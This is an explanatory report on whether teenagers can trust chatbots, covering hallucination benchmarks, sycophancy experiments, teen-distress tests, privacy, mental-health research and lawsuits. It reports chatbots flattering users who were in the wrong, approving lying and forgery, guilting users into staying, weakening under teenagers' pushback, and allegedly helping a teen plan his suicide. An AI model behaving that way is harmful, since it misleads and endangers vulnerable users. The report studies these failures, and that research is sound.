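AA-Omniscience, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, is one of the more useful tests of factual knowledge. It launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Many tests give no marks for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. AA-Omniscience deducts marks for wrong answers, so a model scores higher by admitting it doesn't know than by answering wrongly.

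The test produces two percentages that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that it did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (all questions − correct answers)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%. Out of 100 questions, it therefore answers 58 correctly. Of the other 42, it answers 11%, or about 5, incorrectly and declines the remaining 37. About 93% of the 63 or so answers it gives are therefore correct.

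Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a hallucination rate of 50%, which sounds as if half its answers were false. Its accuracy follows from its overall score of 48, because that score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. (For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 48 − 2 gives its published score of 46.) If a is the accuracy of Opus 5.5, then:

a − 0.5 × (100 − a) = 48, so a ≈ 65

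Opus 5.5 gets about 65 questions right and 17 wrong, so about one in five of its answers is false. It answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also makes over three times as many errors.

| Model | Right, of 100 | Wrong | Declined | Correct share of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (November 2025, older questions) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 44% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
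| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

The row for GPT-5 uses results from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper on the test. At the time, all but three models were more likely to answer a question wrongly than correctly. Progress since then has been fast but uneven. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October the firm replaced some of the questions, removing those that had become too easy, according to its announcement of the new index (2026). GPT-6 Astra's rate on the new set was 50%, but the rate for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was 59% in November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Only Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher accuracy than GPT-6.2 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have got at least as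 many questions right as Opus 5.5. It can therefore have answered at most about 20 of every 100 questions wrongly, so up to about 24% of the answers it gave were false.

OpenAI has reported much lower hallucination rates. According to Fortune (2026), the company's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, and later the same day 2%. Neither figure can measure the same thing as the 51%. A headline about a chatbot's hallucination rate means little unless it includes which questions the chatbot answered and what the percentage is a share of.

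Most questions teenagers ask are easier than those in AA-Omniscience. A chatbot that fails on an obscure point of commercial law can still explain photosynthesis or give the date of the moon landing. However, Artificial Analysis ran these models at their high or maximum effort settings, and Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. A student with a free account probably gets a smaller or faster model, which may answer fewer questions correctly.

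### Compared with asking a person

AA-Omniscience has no scores for parents or teachers, but hardly any of them could probably answer half of its several thousand difficult questions on dozens of topics. However, a parent who knows nothing about commercial law will usually say so, or at least sound doubtful. A chatbot's wrong answers often read just like its right ones, so the student has no warning.

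So the 47% of young people in England who would trust AI over a human to check a fact are mostly being sensible, unless the human is an expert in the subject. It would be even more sensible to verify the AI's answer on anything important, especially with a model that seldom answers "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

People do better than chatbots when the answer depends on something that isn't in the question. A teacher knows what she said in class and what she'll put in the test. The 15-year-old in Etzioni's article asked AI whether the pain in her side was serious. A chatbot might well list more causes of such pain than her mother could, but her mother could see whether she was pale, press on the spot and drive her to a doctor. The chatbot has only the girl's description, and she may not know which details matter.

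The same goes for quarrels. However good a chatbot's information about psychology is, it has only the user's account of what happened and no way to get the other person's. Chatbots could make up for this by being careful about taking sides, but they generally aren't.

### Why chatbots take the user's side

We don't know of any reason to think that a chatbot wishes its users well or ill. Trust in its goodwill can still be justified in a practical sense if its replies tend to serve the user's interests. The main reason to doubt that they do is sycophancy, which comes partly from how companies train chatbots.

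After a language model has learned to produce text, its developers usually refine it with human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A separate program learns to predict these choices and scores possible replies, and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score higher. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) traces sycophancy at least partly to these preferences, because people reward agreeable answers.

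Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that she has stopped speaking to her best friend, who forgot her birthday. The chatbot could reply that anyone would be hurt, or it could ask whether the friend might be having a hard time. If 60% of raters prefer the first reply, it gets the higher score. Training then pushes the chatbot towards the higher-scoring reply every time, not 60% of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the chatbot, even if nobody intended it to flatter users.

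Companies have some reason to limit sycophancy. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update after users complained that it had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. But subtle agreement is harder to notice than gushing praise, and people who like it will return to a chatbot that offers it.

### The Stanford experiments

The best evidence on sycophantic advice comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Stanford University. They first measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong.

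The models sided with the writers of those posts 51% of the time. They also approved of 47% of the harmful actions, which included lying and forging a signature. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

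The study's best-known result is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On the general requests for advice, human advisers approved 39% of the time and the models were 48% above that. This would put the models at about 87% if the gap is in percentage points, but only 58% if it means 48% more than 39%. For the Reddit posts, the human figure is zero by design, so only a difference in points makes sense.

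Next, the researchers tested how such replies affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the chatbot, instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

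On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in imagined conflicts: 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for making amends. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. One reason may be that the approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

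People also trusted the approving chatbot more. Cheng and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint that, in the live conversations, participants rated the approving version 9% higher on "moral trust", a measure with items such as whether the chatbot "has goodwill". They were also 13% more inclined to use it again. But the researchers had decided in advance that this version would approve, regardless of how participants had behaved. A student's feeling that a chatbot means well is therefore weak evidence that its advice is good for her, because a chatbot can produce that feeling just by agreeing with her.

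Distrusting a chatbot didn't protect people from its influence either. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told that an AI wrote it trusted it less and thought its advice was worse, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Participants also rated the approving and disapproving chatbots as equally objective. So a teenager who says she doesn't really trust ChatGPT may still ask it about a quarrel with her sister and end up more convinced that her sister was at fault.

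The experiments have limits. They had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves, not from approval making them overconfident. The researchers left out a neutral reply partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approving. In the live conversations, the conflicts were ambiguous, and some people who thought they were right may well have been. The researchers also measured what people intended to do right after one conversation, not whether they later apologized.

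The participants were also older than schoolchildren, with an average age of 38. Teenagers have had fewer conflicts to learn from, which could make them easier to sway. But some of the young people Hopelab interviewed had noticed that AI agrees with everything, and teenagers may have friends and parents who contradict them daily. An experiment with teenagers would be needed to find out whether the effect is larger or smaller for them.

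### Are newer chatbots less sycophantic?

The Stanford team tested models between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced most of them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested somewhat newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They compared the apps the public uses with the programming interfaces that developers and most researchers use. Apps often add their own instructions, for example to be warm and supportive, so the same model can behave differently in an app than through a programming interface.

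Sycophancy was generally worse in the apps than through the programming interface. Among other things, the researchers measured whether replies softened criticism or validated a user whom the Reddit forum had judged to be at fault. The largest difference was an odds ratio of 7.56. At that ratio, if a model showed one kind of sycophancy in 50% of its replies through the programming interface, it would show it in 88% of its replies in the app.

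They also gave each model the same conflict from both sides. In one pair, the first message comes from a 15-year-old who is angry that her mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the second comes from the mother, who asks whether she was wrong to go. A model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong is contradicting itself, or at least telling each what she wants to hear. DeepSeek's model did this in 82% of pairs through the programming interface but only 43% in the app, so an app's extra instructions can also reduce sycophancy.

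These results matter for most research on the subject, since 96% of the 113 studies in a recent review tested models mainly through programming interfaces. Teenagers use the apps, so they probably get more flattery than most of the research suggests.

Sycophancy can be reduced. The Stanford researchers found that even making a model begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a training method to reduce sycophancy and also measures whether the model becomes too critical, which is a risk with teenagers. If a boy whose classmates bully him asks whether he brought it on himself, a chatbot that looks for fault in whoever is asking could do him more harm than a flattering one.

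Some chatbots also discourage users from leaving, which is a more obvious problem than agreeing too much. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which studies accounts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots, describes a character that acts upset when the user plans to be away. A friend may also be sad to see someone go, but an invented character's sadness mainly serves to keep the user in the app, so it is hard to call it goodwill.

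### How chatbots answer teenagers in distress

Goodwill matters most when a teenager is in danger. Many earlier tests gave a chatbot one message, such as a question about suicide, and graded the reply. But teenagers may hint at a problem for some time before they name it, and may refuse help.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations. Twelve clinicians helped design the test and wrote 106 situations involving teenagers aged 13 to 17. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 messages. When the chatbot suggested telling a parent, for example, the researchers continued the same conversation in two versions, one where the teenager agreed and one where the teenager declined. Any later difference between the versions was mostly due to the teenager's reaction. Another language model graded the chatbots' replies on 22 criteria, such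 as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, stayed within its limits on medical advice and avoided encouraging emotional dependence.

The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria. When the researchers added an instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and discourage dependence, the failure rate fell to 24.9%. The improvement was greatest for emotional dependence, where failures fell from 54% to 15%. So a paragraph of instructions can fix a large part of the problem, as long as the company knows that the user is a teenager. It might not help someone who signed up with a false date of birth.

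The same instruction hardly helped with the most dangerous subjects. With or without it, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. For self-harm, the failure rate stayed near 75%.

The test counts missed and late responses as failures, as well as harmful ones, so these percentages don't mean that chatbots encouraged self-harm in three out of four conversations. Clinicians want to know whether a teenager is safe right now, whether she has hurt herself recently, what she has access to and who could help. A chatbot that replies kindly and gives a helpline number but never asks about any of this could fail. Many parents and most 15-year-old friends would probably fail too. But unlike a chatbot, a worried friend who doesn't ask the right questions can still tell an adult or come over.

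Chatbots also failed more often under pressure. When the simulated teenager pushed back after a refusal, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points without the added instruction, and more than 80% of the chatbots got worse. When the teenager turned down outside help, more than 90% did worse on emotional dependence. This looks much like sycophancy. A girl who says that she can't tell her parents and that only the chatbot understands her is asking it to agree when she most needs someone to challenge her.

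No real teenagers took part, but clinicians rated the simulated one "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments. The researchers also used programming interfaces, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT and other apps. Those apps may have safeguards for teenagers that the test didn't include, but Klem and Peters found that apps can also make a model more eager to please.

### Who can read the conversations?

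Etzioni introduces the chatbot as a tool that will answer children's embarrassing questions and "never tell anyone they asked". He is right as far as classmates are concerned. At home or at school, the questions are probably most likely to get out when a brother or a friend picks up an unlocked phone and scrolls through the chat history.

A chatbot app sends each message to its company's computers, which produce the reply and normally save both under the user's account. What happens to them after that depends on the company's rules. The rules below date from 2025, and companies revise them often, so it is worth checking the current version before relying on them.

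Several companies trained their models on users' conversations, usually with a setting to turn this off. In 2025, Anthropic, which required Claude users to be at least 18, began asking them whether it could train on their chats. It kept the chats of those who agreed for up to five years. Meta announced that it would use conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements people see, starting in December 2025 in most countries. A student who tells Meta's chatbot about her skin problems might see advertisements for creams.

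Employees or contractors may also read some chats. Google told Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see, and kept reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Most people wouldn't call that a private conversation, though a student may not mind a reviewer reading her chat, since the two will probably never meet.

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if it sees signs that the teenager is in acute distress. The company also said it might contact the police about an imminent threat to other people. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s.

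Parental alerts show how trust in confidentiality can conflict with trust in goodwill. A chatbot that never tells anyone can't bring anyone to help a girl who is about to hurt herself. But if teenagers expect it to tell their parents, some will stop mentioning such thoughts, or move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Doctors and school counsellors have the same problem. Mock and colleagues note that adolescents often fear that a professional they confide in will call their parents.

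Courts can obtain conversations too. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users had deleted. The obligation to keep new conversations lasted until September. One of the young people Hopelab interviewed thought they could delete a ChatGPT log, but that summer, deleting a chat only removed it from the user's view. The newspaper was not interested in users' private lives. The chance that a court will ever look at a particular teenager's chats is tiny, though it is higher for someone who becomes involved in a criminal case or a custody dispute.

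Leaving a name out of chats protects privacy less than it seems to. Two of the Americans CNTI interviewed worried that their full history of questions could identify or compromise them even without their names. They were probably right, because a few months of someone's chats may mention their school, sport, part-time job and parents' divorce, and few people fit all four. But neither knew how the company used their data, and they took no precautions beyond leaving out certain details.

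### Is a friend, a parent or a counsellor safer?

A friend isn't bound by any rules and may quickly tell many classmates a secret. Teenagers know this risk best, and a chatbot avoids it. But a friend remembers only roughly what she heard, and others may not believe her. A leak of a chat history is less likely, but it could be much worse because the record is word for word, searchable and dated.

Parents seldom have a reason to spread a secret widely, although they may discuss it with each other or call the school. A student can tell a chatbot something and keep it from her parents, as long as the company doesn't alert them and they don't check her phone.

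The closest comparison is a school counsellor, who also listens to many students and keeps some records. Professional rules generally require American school counsellors to keep what a student tells them confidential, unless someone is in serious danger or the law requires disclosure, as with suspected abuse. A good counsellor explains these exceptions before the student says anything important. Chatbot companies put their exceptions in a privacy policy that few 16-year-olds will read and that the company can change later. A counsellor who breaks the rules can lose her job, and the student knows whom to complain about.

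In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pointed out that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal protection that conversations with a therapist, doctor or lawyer have, and he thought they should have something similar. Conversations with a school counsellor often have weaker protection than those with a therapist, and the rules vary from state to state, so the gap between ChatGPT and a school counsellor is smaller than the gap between ChatGPT and a clinic. Still, a student with a secret that could get her into legal trouble would be safer telling a lawyer than a chatbot or a school counsellor.

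## What happens to young people who confide in chatbots?

Probably nothing dramatic happens to most young people who confide in chatbots. Young people who turn to chatbots for emotional support have worse mental health on average than those who don't, but that is partly because unhappy people look for support. In two randomized trials, lasting three and four weeks, assigned chatbot use had no significant effect on loneliness, but almost all the evidence from trials is about adults. Several teenagers have died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. Some of their families have sued the companies, and the companies have denied responsibility or settled.

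### The surveys of autumn 2026

On 30 October 2026, Chatterjee reported on two new American surveys for NPR, the public radio network. One, by Common Sense Media, showed how early children start using chatbots. The other was by the Jed Foundation (JED), a nonprofit that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults. It found that students who used AI when they were in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and to have a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts.

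The Jed Foundation (2026) previewed results from its survey of more than 5,500 middle and high school students, conducted between October 2025 and April 2026. The students came from 21 schools and school districts enrolled in the foundation's own programmes. Some of those schools may have joined because they were already worried about their students, so the percentages may not hold for American schools in general. Students who used AI for companionship or for advice on solving problems were lonelier and had poorer mental health.

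The preview doesn't give the size of any of these differences, so "more likely" could mean a gap of 3 percentage points or 30. The headline of The Jed Foundation's October press release, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), will alarm many parents, but even a real link can be too weak for them to infer much about any one child.

Nearly three in five of the students JED surveyed had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. That is too many for all of them to be in serious trouble, and these feelings can come from very ordinary worries. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told Chatterjee that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?"

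On 10 November, Education Week published an interview headlined *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health* (Langreo, 2026). Its summary links some uses of AI to worse mental health and well-being. This closely matches JED's findings, so the interview is probably about the same research. If so, the two news stories count as one piece of evidence.

An earlier Common Sense Media survey does give effect sizes. The polling company SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for it in March 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) found that 54% of those who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of those who used it less often or never. About 290 children used AI daily and about 325 rarely or never, so the 21-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 8 points before weighting and is very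 unlikely to be due to chance.

But "AI" in that survey included the summaries above search results, so a child could use AI every day without confiding in a chatbot. Teenagers were also more likely than younger children to use AI daily (29% against 17%). If they are lonelier too, age alone would produce part of the gap.

In the survey, 45% of children who used AI and were lonely at least sometimes had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of those who were hardly ever or never lonely. The gap was similar between child users who found it hard to make friends and those who didn't (48% against 31%). Loneliness was linked to confiding in AI, but most of the lonely children hadn't done so, and nearly a third of the others had.

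*One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 students at the University of Bath. In the previous six months, 25.1% had used AI for mental health support, and those with the lowest well-being were more likely to rely on it.

### Which comes first, the distress or the chatbot?

People who see a doctor are less healthy on average than people who don't, and hardly anyone concludes that doctors make people ill. Chatbots could look harmful for the same reason. Take 1,000 students, 200 of them in distress, and suppose that chatbots have no effect on anyone. If half of the distressed students and a quarter of the other 800 turn to a chatbot for support, it will have 300 users, of whom 100 are in distress:

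100 ÷ 300 ≈ 33%

The other 100 distressed students make up only 14% of the 700 who don't use the chatbot. A survey would show distress to be more than twice as common among users, even though the chatbot had no effect on their distress.

Kayla Anderson, who led the JED research, told Chatterjee that its data can't show whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether students in distress turn to AI more. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who had no part in either survey, thinks both may be happening. She said preliminary data from other researchers suggest that children with worse mental health seek out AI, which may then make their problems worse. A boy who feels left out might tell a chatbot instead of a friend, see less of his friends as a result, and feel more left out.

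What people use a chatbot for seems to matter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review, describes a study of young adults. Those who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had less of both and were less lonely. This counts against the idea that all chatbot use is harmful, but it doesn't show that learning with AI protects anyone, because people who feel well probably find it easier to study.

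The same review cites one of the few studies that followed adolescents over time. In that study of Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health later. This supports the view that distress usually comes first. However, young people can also depend on AI for schoolwork. In the Common Sense Media survey, 42% of children who used AI daily said it would be hard to go without it for a month, and some of them probably had homework in mind.

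### What the randomized trials found

In a randomized trial, the researchers choose at random what each participant does. The groups should then start out about equally unhappy, so a clear difference at the end probably comes from what the researchers assigned.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest such trials of chatbots, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Over four weeks, 981 adults exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it.

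None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The comparison between personal and non-personal conversations is the closest to a test of confiding. Each type had roughly 330 participants, so the trial would probably have detected even a fairly small difference, of more than about 0.2 standard deviations. But discussing personal matters at a researcher's request may affect people differently from confiding in a chatbot when they are miserable.

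The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots. The revised version no longer reports this, so news stories from that spring are out of date on this point.

In the best-known result, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so this is a correlation like those in the surveys, and lonelier people may have talked to the chatbot more. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. If that holds for teenagers, those who feel free to talk to a chatbot but don't trust it may be at less risk than those who do trust it.

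Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants chatted with Replika, an AI companion app, for 21 days while a comparison group played word games. Participants spent at least ten minutes on their task on an average of 6.6 days a week, which is unusually diligent.

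The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. After one and two weeks, the Replika group felt a stronger desire to connect socially than the other group, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. If a companion chatbot satisfied people's need for company, their desire to connect should have fallen.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also reports, in its summary of the trial, that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot when the researchers checked four weeks later. This counts against the claim that AI companions are inherently addictive. But the trial had only 183 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Most of them presumably had no wish for an AI companion, unlike the people who seek one out.

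OpenAI and MIT recruited only adults, and Replika is officially for adults too. A 15-year-old has less experience of friendship to compare a chatbot with, and the trials' three or four weeks are a small part of a school year. The trials make it less likely that a few minutes of chatbot use a day harms the average adult, but they leave the effects on teenagers quite uncertain.

### Following users for longer

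*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed American users of Character.AI for about a year. All were adults, with an average age of 30. Of the 1,182 people who took the first survey, 439 answered the second. By then, 108 of the 439, or about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the start confided in them more a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how much they had confided before. One standard deviation more intensive use went with 0.28 standard deviations more disclosure. People who confided more at the start didn't go on to use chatbots more intensively. These results give some support to Kashyap Rajesh's description of users gradually moving from essay help to talking about breakups, although the people studied were adults who had all chosen an app of invented characters, not a homework helper.

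Those who used chatbots more intensively at the time of the second survey had slightly lower well-being, allowing for their well-being a year earlier. They also spent less time with other people in person. A standard deviation more chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 of well-being. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through time with people:

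0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.024

That is tiny. It would be about 0.04 of a point on a seven-point question about life satisfaction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that less time with people mainly explains the link between chatbots and lower well-being, but this seems too strong. The remaining link, about 0.06, wasn't statistically significant, but it was more than twice as large as the part explained by less time with people.

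The researchers also measured time with people only in the second survey, so chatbots may have taken time away from friends, or people who had lost touch with their friends may have turned to chatbots. Another weakness is that the study lost 63% of its participants. Most of them had left the website that recruited them, but those who returned had been less happy and had used chatbots less intensively from the start. The researchers corrected for this as well as they could.

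Chatbots might also ease loneliness in one way and worsen it in another. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports on students surveyed three times over a short period. Those who felt supported by chatbots at the second survey tended to be less lonely at the third. But students who felt supported by chatbots also became more anxious about social situations, and the more anxious students later felt lonelier. A study that measured only loneliness might find little overall effect, because the two effects could roughly cancel out.

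### Relief, practice and someone to ask

There is fairly good evidence that chatbots bring short-term relief. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, describes experiments in which adults felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. It helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. This is compatible with the Replika trial, because a chatbot can cheer people up for an evening without changing how lonely they are three weeks later.

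The Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health found a similar pattern in a survey of over 1,300 people aged 13 to 24. According to the foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, those who used AI for their mental health often felt better in the short term but didn't consistently have good experiences over time. Neutral or negative experiences were more common when AI replaced other care than when it was one source of support among several.

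Chatbots built for treatment have done better. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or at risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by about half among the depressed participants who used Therabot, a much larger improvement than in a group still waiting for access. Experts had helped write the conversations used to train Therabot, and staff monitored its exchanges with participants. Teenagers who confide in ChatGPT have neither advantage. In the Surgo Health survey, 69% of the young people who used AI for their mental health used tools not designed for that purpose.

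Some young people use a chatbot to prepare for talking to a person. In the Common Sense Media survey, 40% of children who used AI had practised conversations or social skills with it, including 46% of lonely children and 36% of others. *Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of practice with 40 adults. Some practised conflicts with a simulated opponent, while others studied written material on the same theory. In a real argument afterwards, those who had practised used aggressive tactics 67% less and cooperative ones twice as much. The system taught a specific method of resolving conflicts, so ordinary practice with a chatbot may help less, especially if the chatbot agrees with everything.

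For young people who have no one to confide in, a chatbot may be much better than telling no one. In the Surgo Health survey, 12% had used AI for their mental health, and 65% said they had turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in, according to The Jed Foundation. If the 65% is a share of those users, it is based on only about 160 people, with a margin of error of about 7 points, and means that roughly 8% of all the young people surveyed turned to AI for this reason. Young people were two to three times as likely to have used AI for their mental health if their caregivers hadn't supported them when they asked for help, or if they didn't know they could get professional help.

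Some questions are hard to ask an adult, even in a caring family. Vilcarino (2026) reports in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* that 30% of the minors in Thorn's survey had sought help from a chatbot after something scary or confusing, and 26% had asked about puberty or sexual health. A correct answer about puberty helps a 12-year-old, who might otherwise get a worse one from classmates.

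Chatbots may have saved lives. Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Ninety percent of the students surveyed were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students elsewhere. The 30 may well be right about themselves, but the survey reached only people who were still using Replika, so it would have missed anyone who had died or had left because the chatbot made them feel worse.

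### Deaths and lawsuits

The best-known case against Character.AI concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, that it had sexual conversations with him, and that the company had released it without adequate protection for children. Character.AI expressed its condolences and pointed to new safety features. In court it argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

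In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the case to go ahead and said she wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others that families had brought. A settlement isn't an admission of fault, and the court never decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. According to their complaint, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about wanting to die. They allege that it discouraged him from telling his mother and helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT hadn't caused his death. The company said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used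 it, and that he had broken the company's rules by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards.

Both accounts could be largely accurate. A chatbot can give out a helpline number a hundred times and still respond badly in other messages. OpenAI's point about his earlier suicidal thoughts matters to the question of cause, but less to whether ChatGPT responded as it should, because teenagers with that history most need a good response.

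Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

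The states may have an easier task than the families, because they may be able to show that OpenAI misled parents about safety without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Winning on that point would not establish much about how often chatbots harm teenagers.

These deaths don't contradict the trials. A trial with 981 people can't detect a harm that affects one user in 100,000, and with hundreds of millions of users, even a harm that rare would affect thousands of people. But the number of users also makes individual cases hard to interpret. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that comes to:

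0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

Among so many people at risk, some would die even if every reply were perfect, and a reply may have kept others alive. A transcript can show that a chatbot answered terribly, but not what would have happened if it had answered well. To find out how replies affect users, researchers would need to compare the outcomes of many similar users who received different replies, and most of the data for that is available only to the companies.

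### Safeguards for minors

New York and California were among the first American states to pass laws specifically on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. The table lists their main requirements, a proposed federal ban, and a measure that OpenAI adopted itself.

| Safeguard | Status | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service | Required in New York and California | Chatbots ignoring or encouraging suicidal thoughts |
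| Reminders that the chatbot isn't human, at least every three hours | Required in New York for all users, and in California for users the company knows are minors, with a suggestion to take a break | Users mistaking it for a person or talking for too long |
| Measures against sexually explicit content | Required in California for users the company knows are minors | Sexual conversations with children |
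| A ban on AI companions for minors, with age checks for everyone | Proposed in the US Senate in October 2025 (the GUARD Act) | Emotional dependence and manipulation |
| Estimating a user's age from how they use the chatbot | Introduced by OpenAI in 2026 | Minors getting the adult version with a false date of birth |

The suicide procedures depend on the chatbot recognizing the danger. Mock and colleagues found that chatbots often fail to respond properly to indirect signs, so a procedure that starts only when a teenager mentions suicide outright would come too late for many.

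The reminders that a chatbot isn't a person are probably less useful than they sound. Most teenagers already know this, and many confide in a chatbot for that reason, so a reminder might encourage a shy teenager to say more. The suggestion to take a break seems more promising, at least for someone who has been chatting for hours.

California's extra protections apply only if the company knows the user is a minor. Chatterjee reports that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, although most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13. Age estimation could identify some of these children, but it will also mistake some adults for children, and those adults may have to prove their age with a photograph or an identity document.

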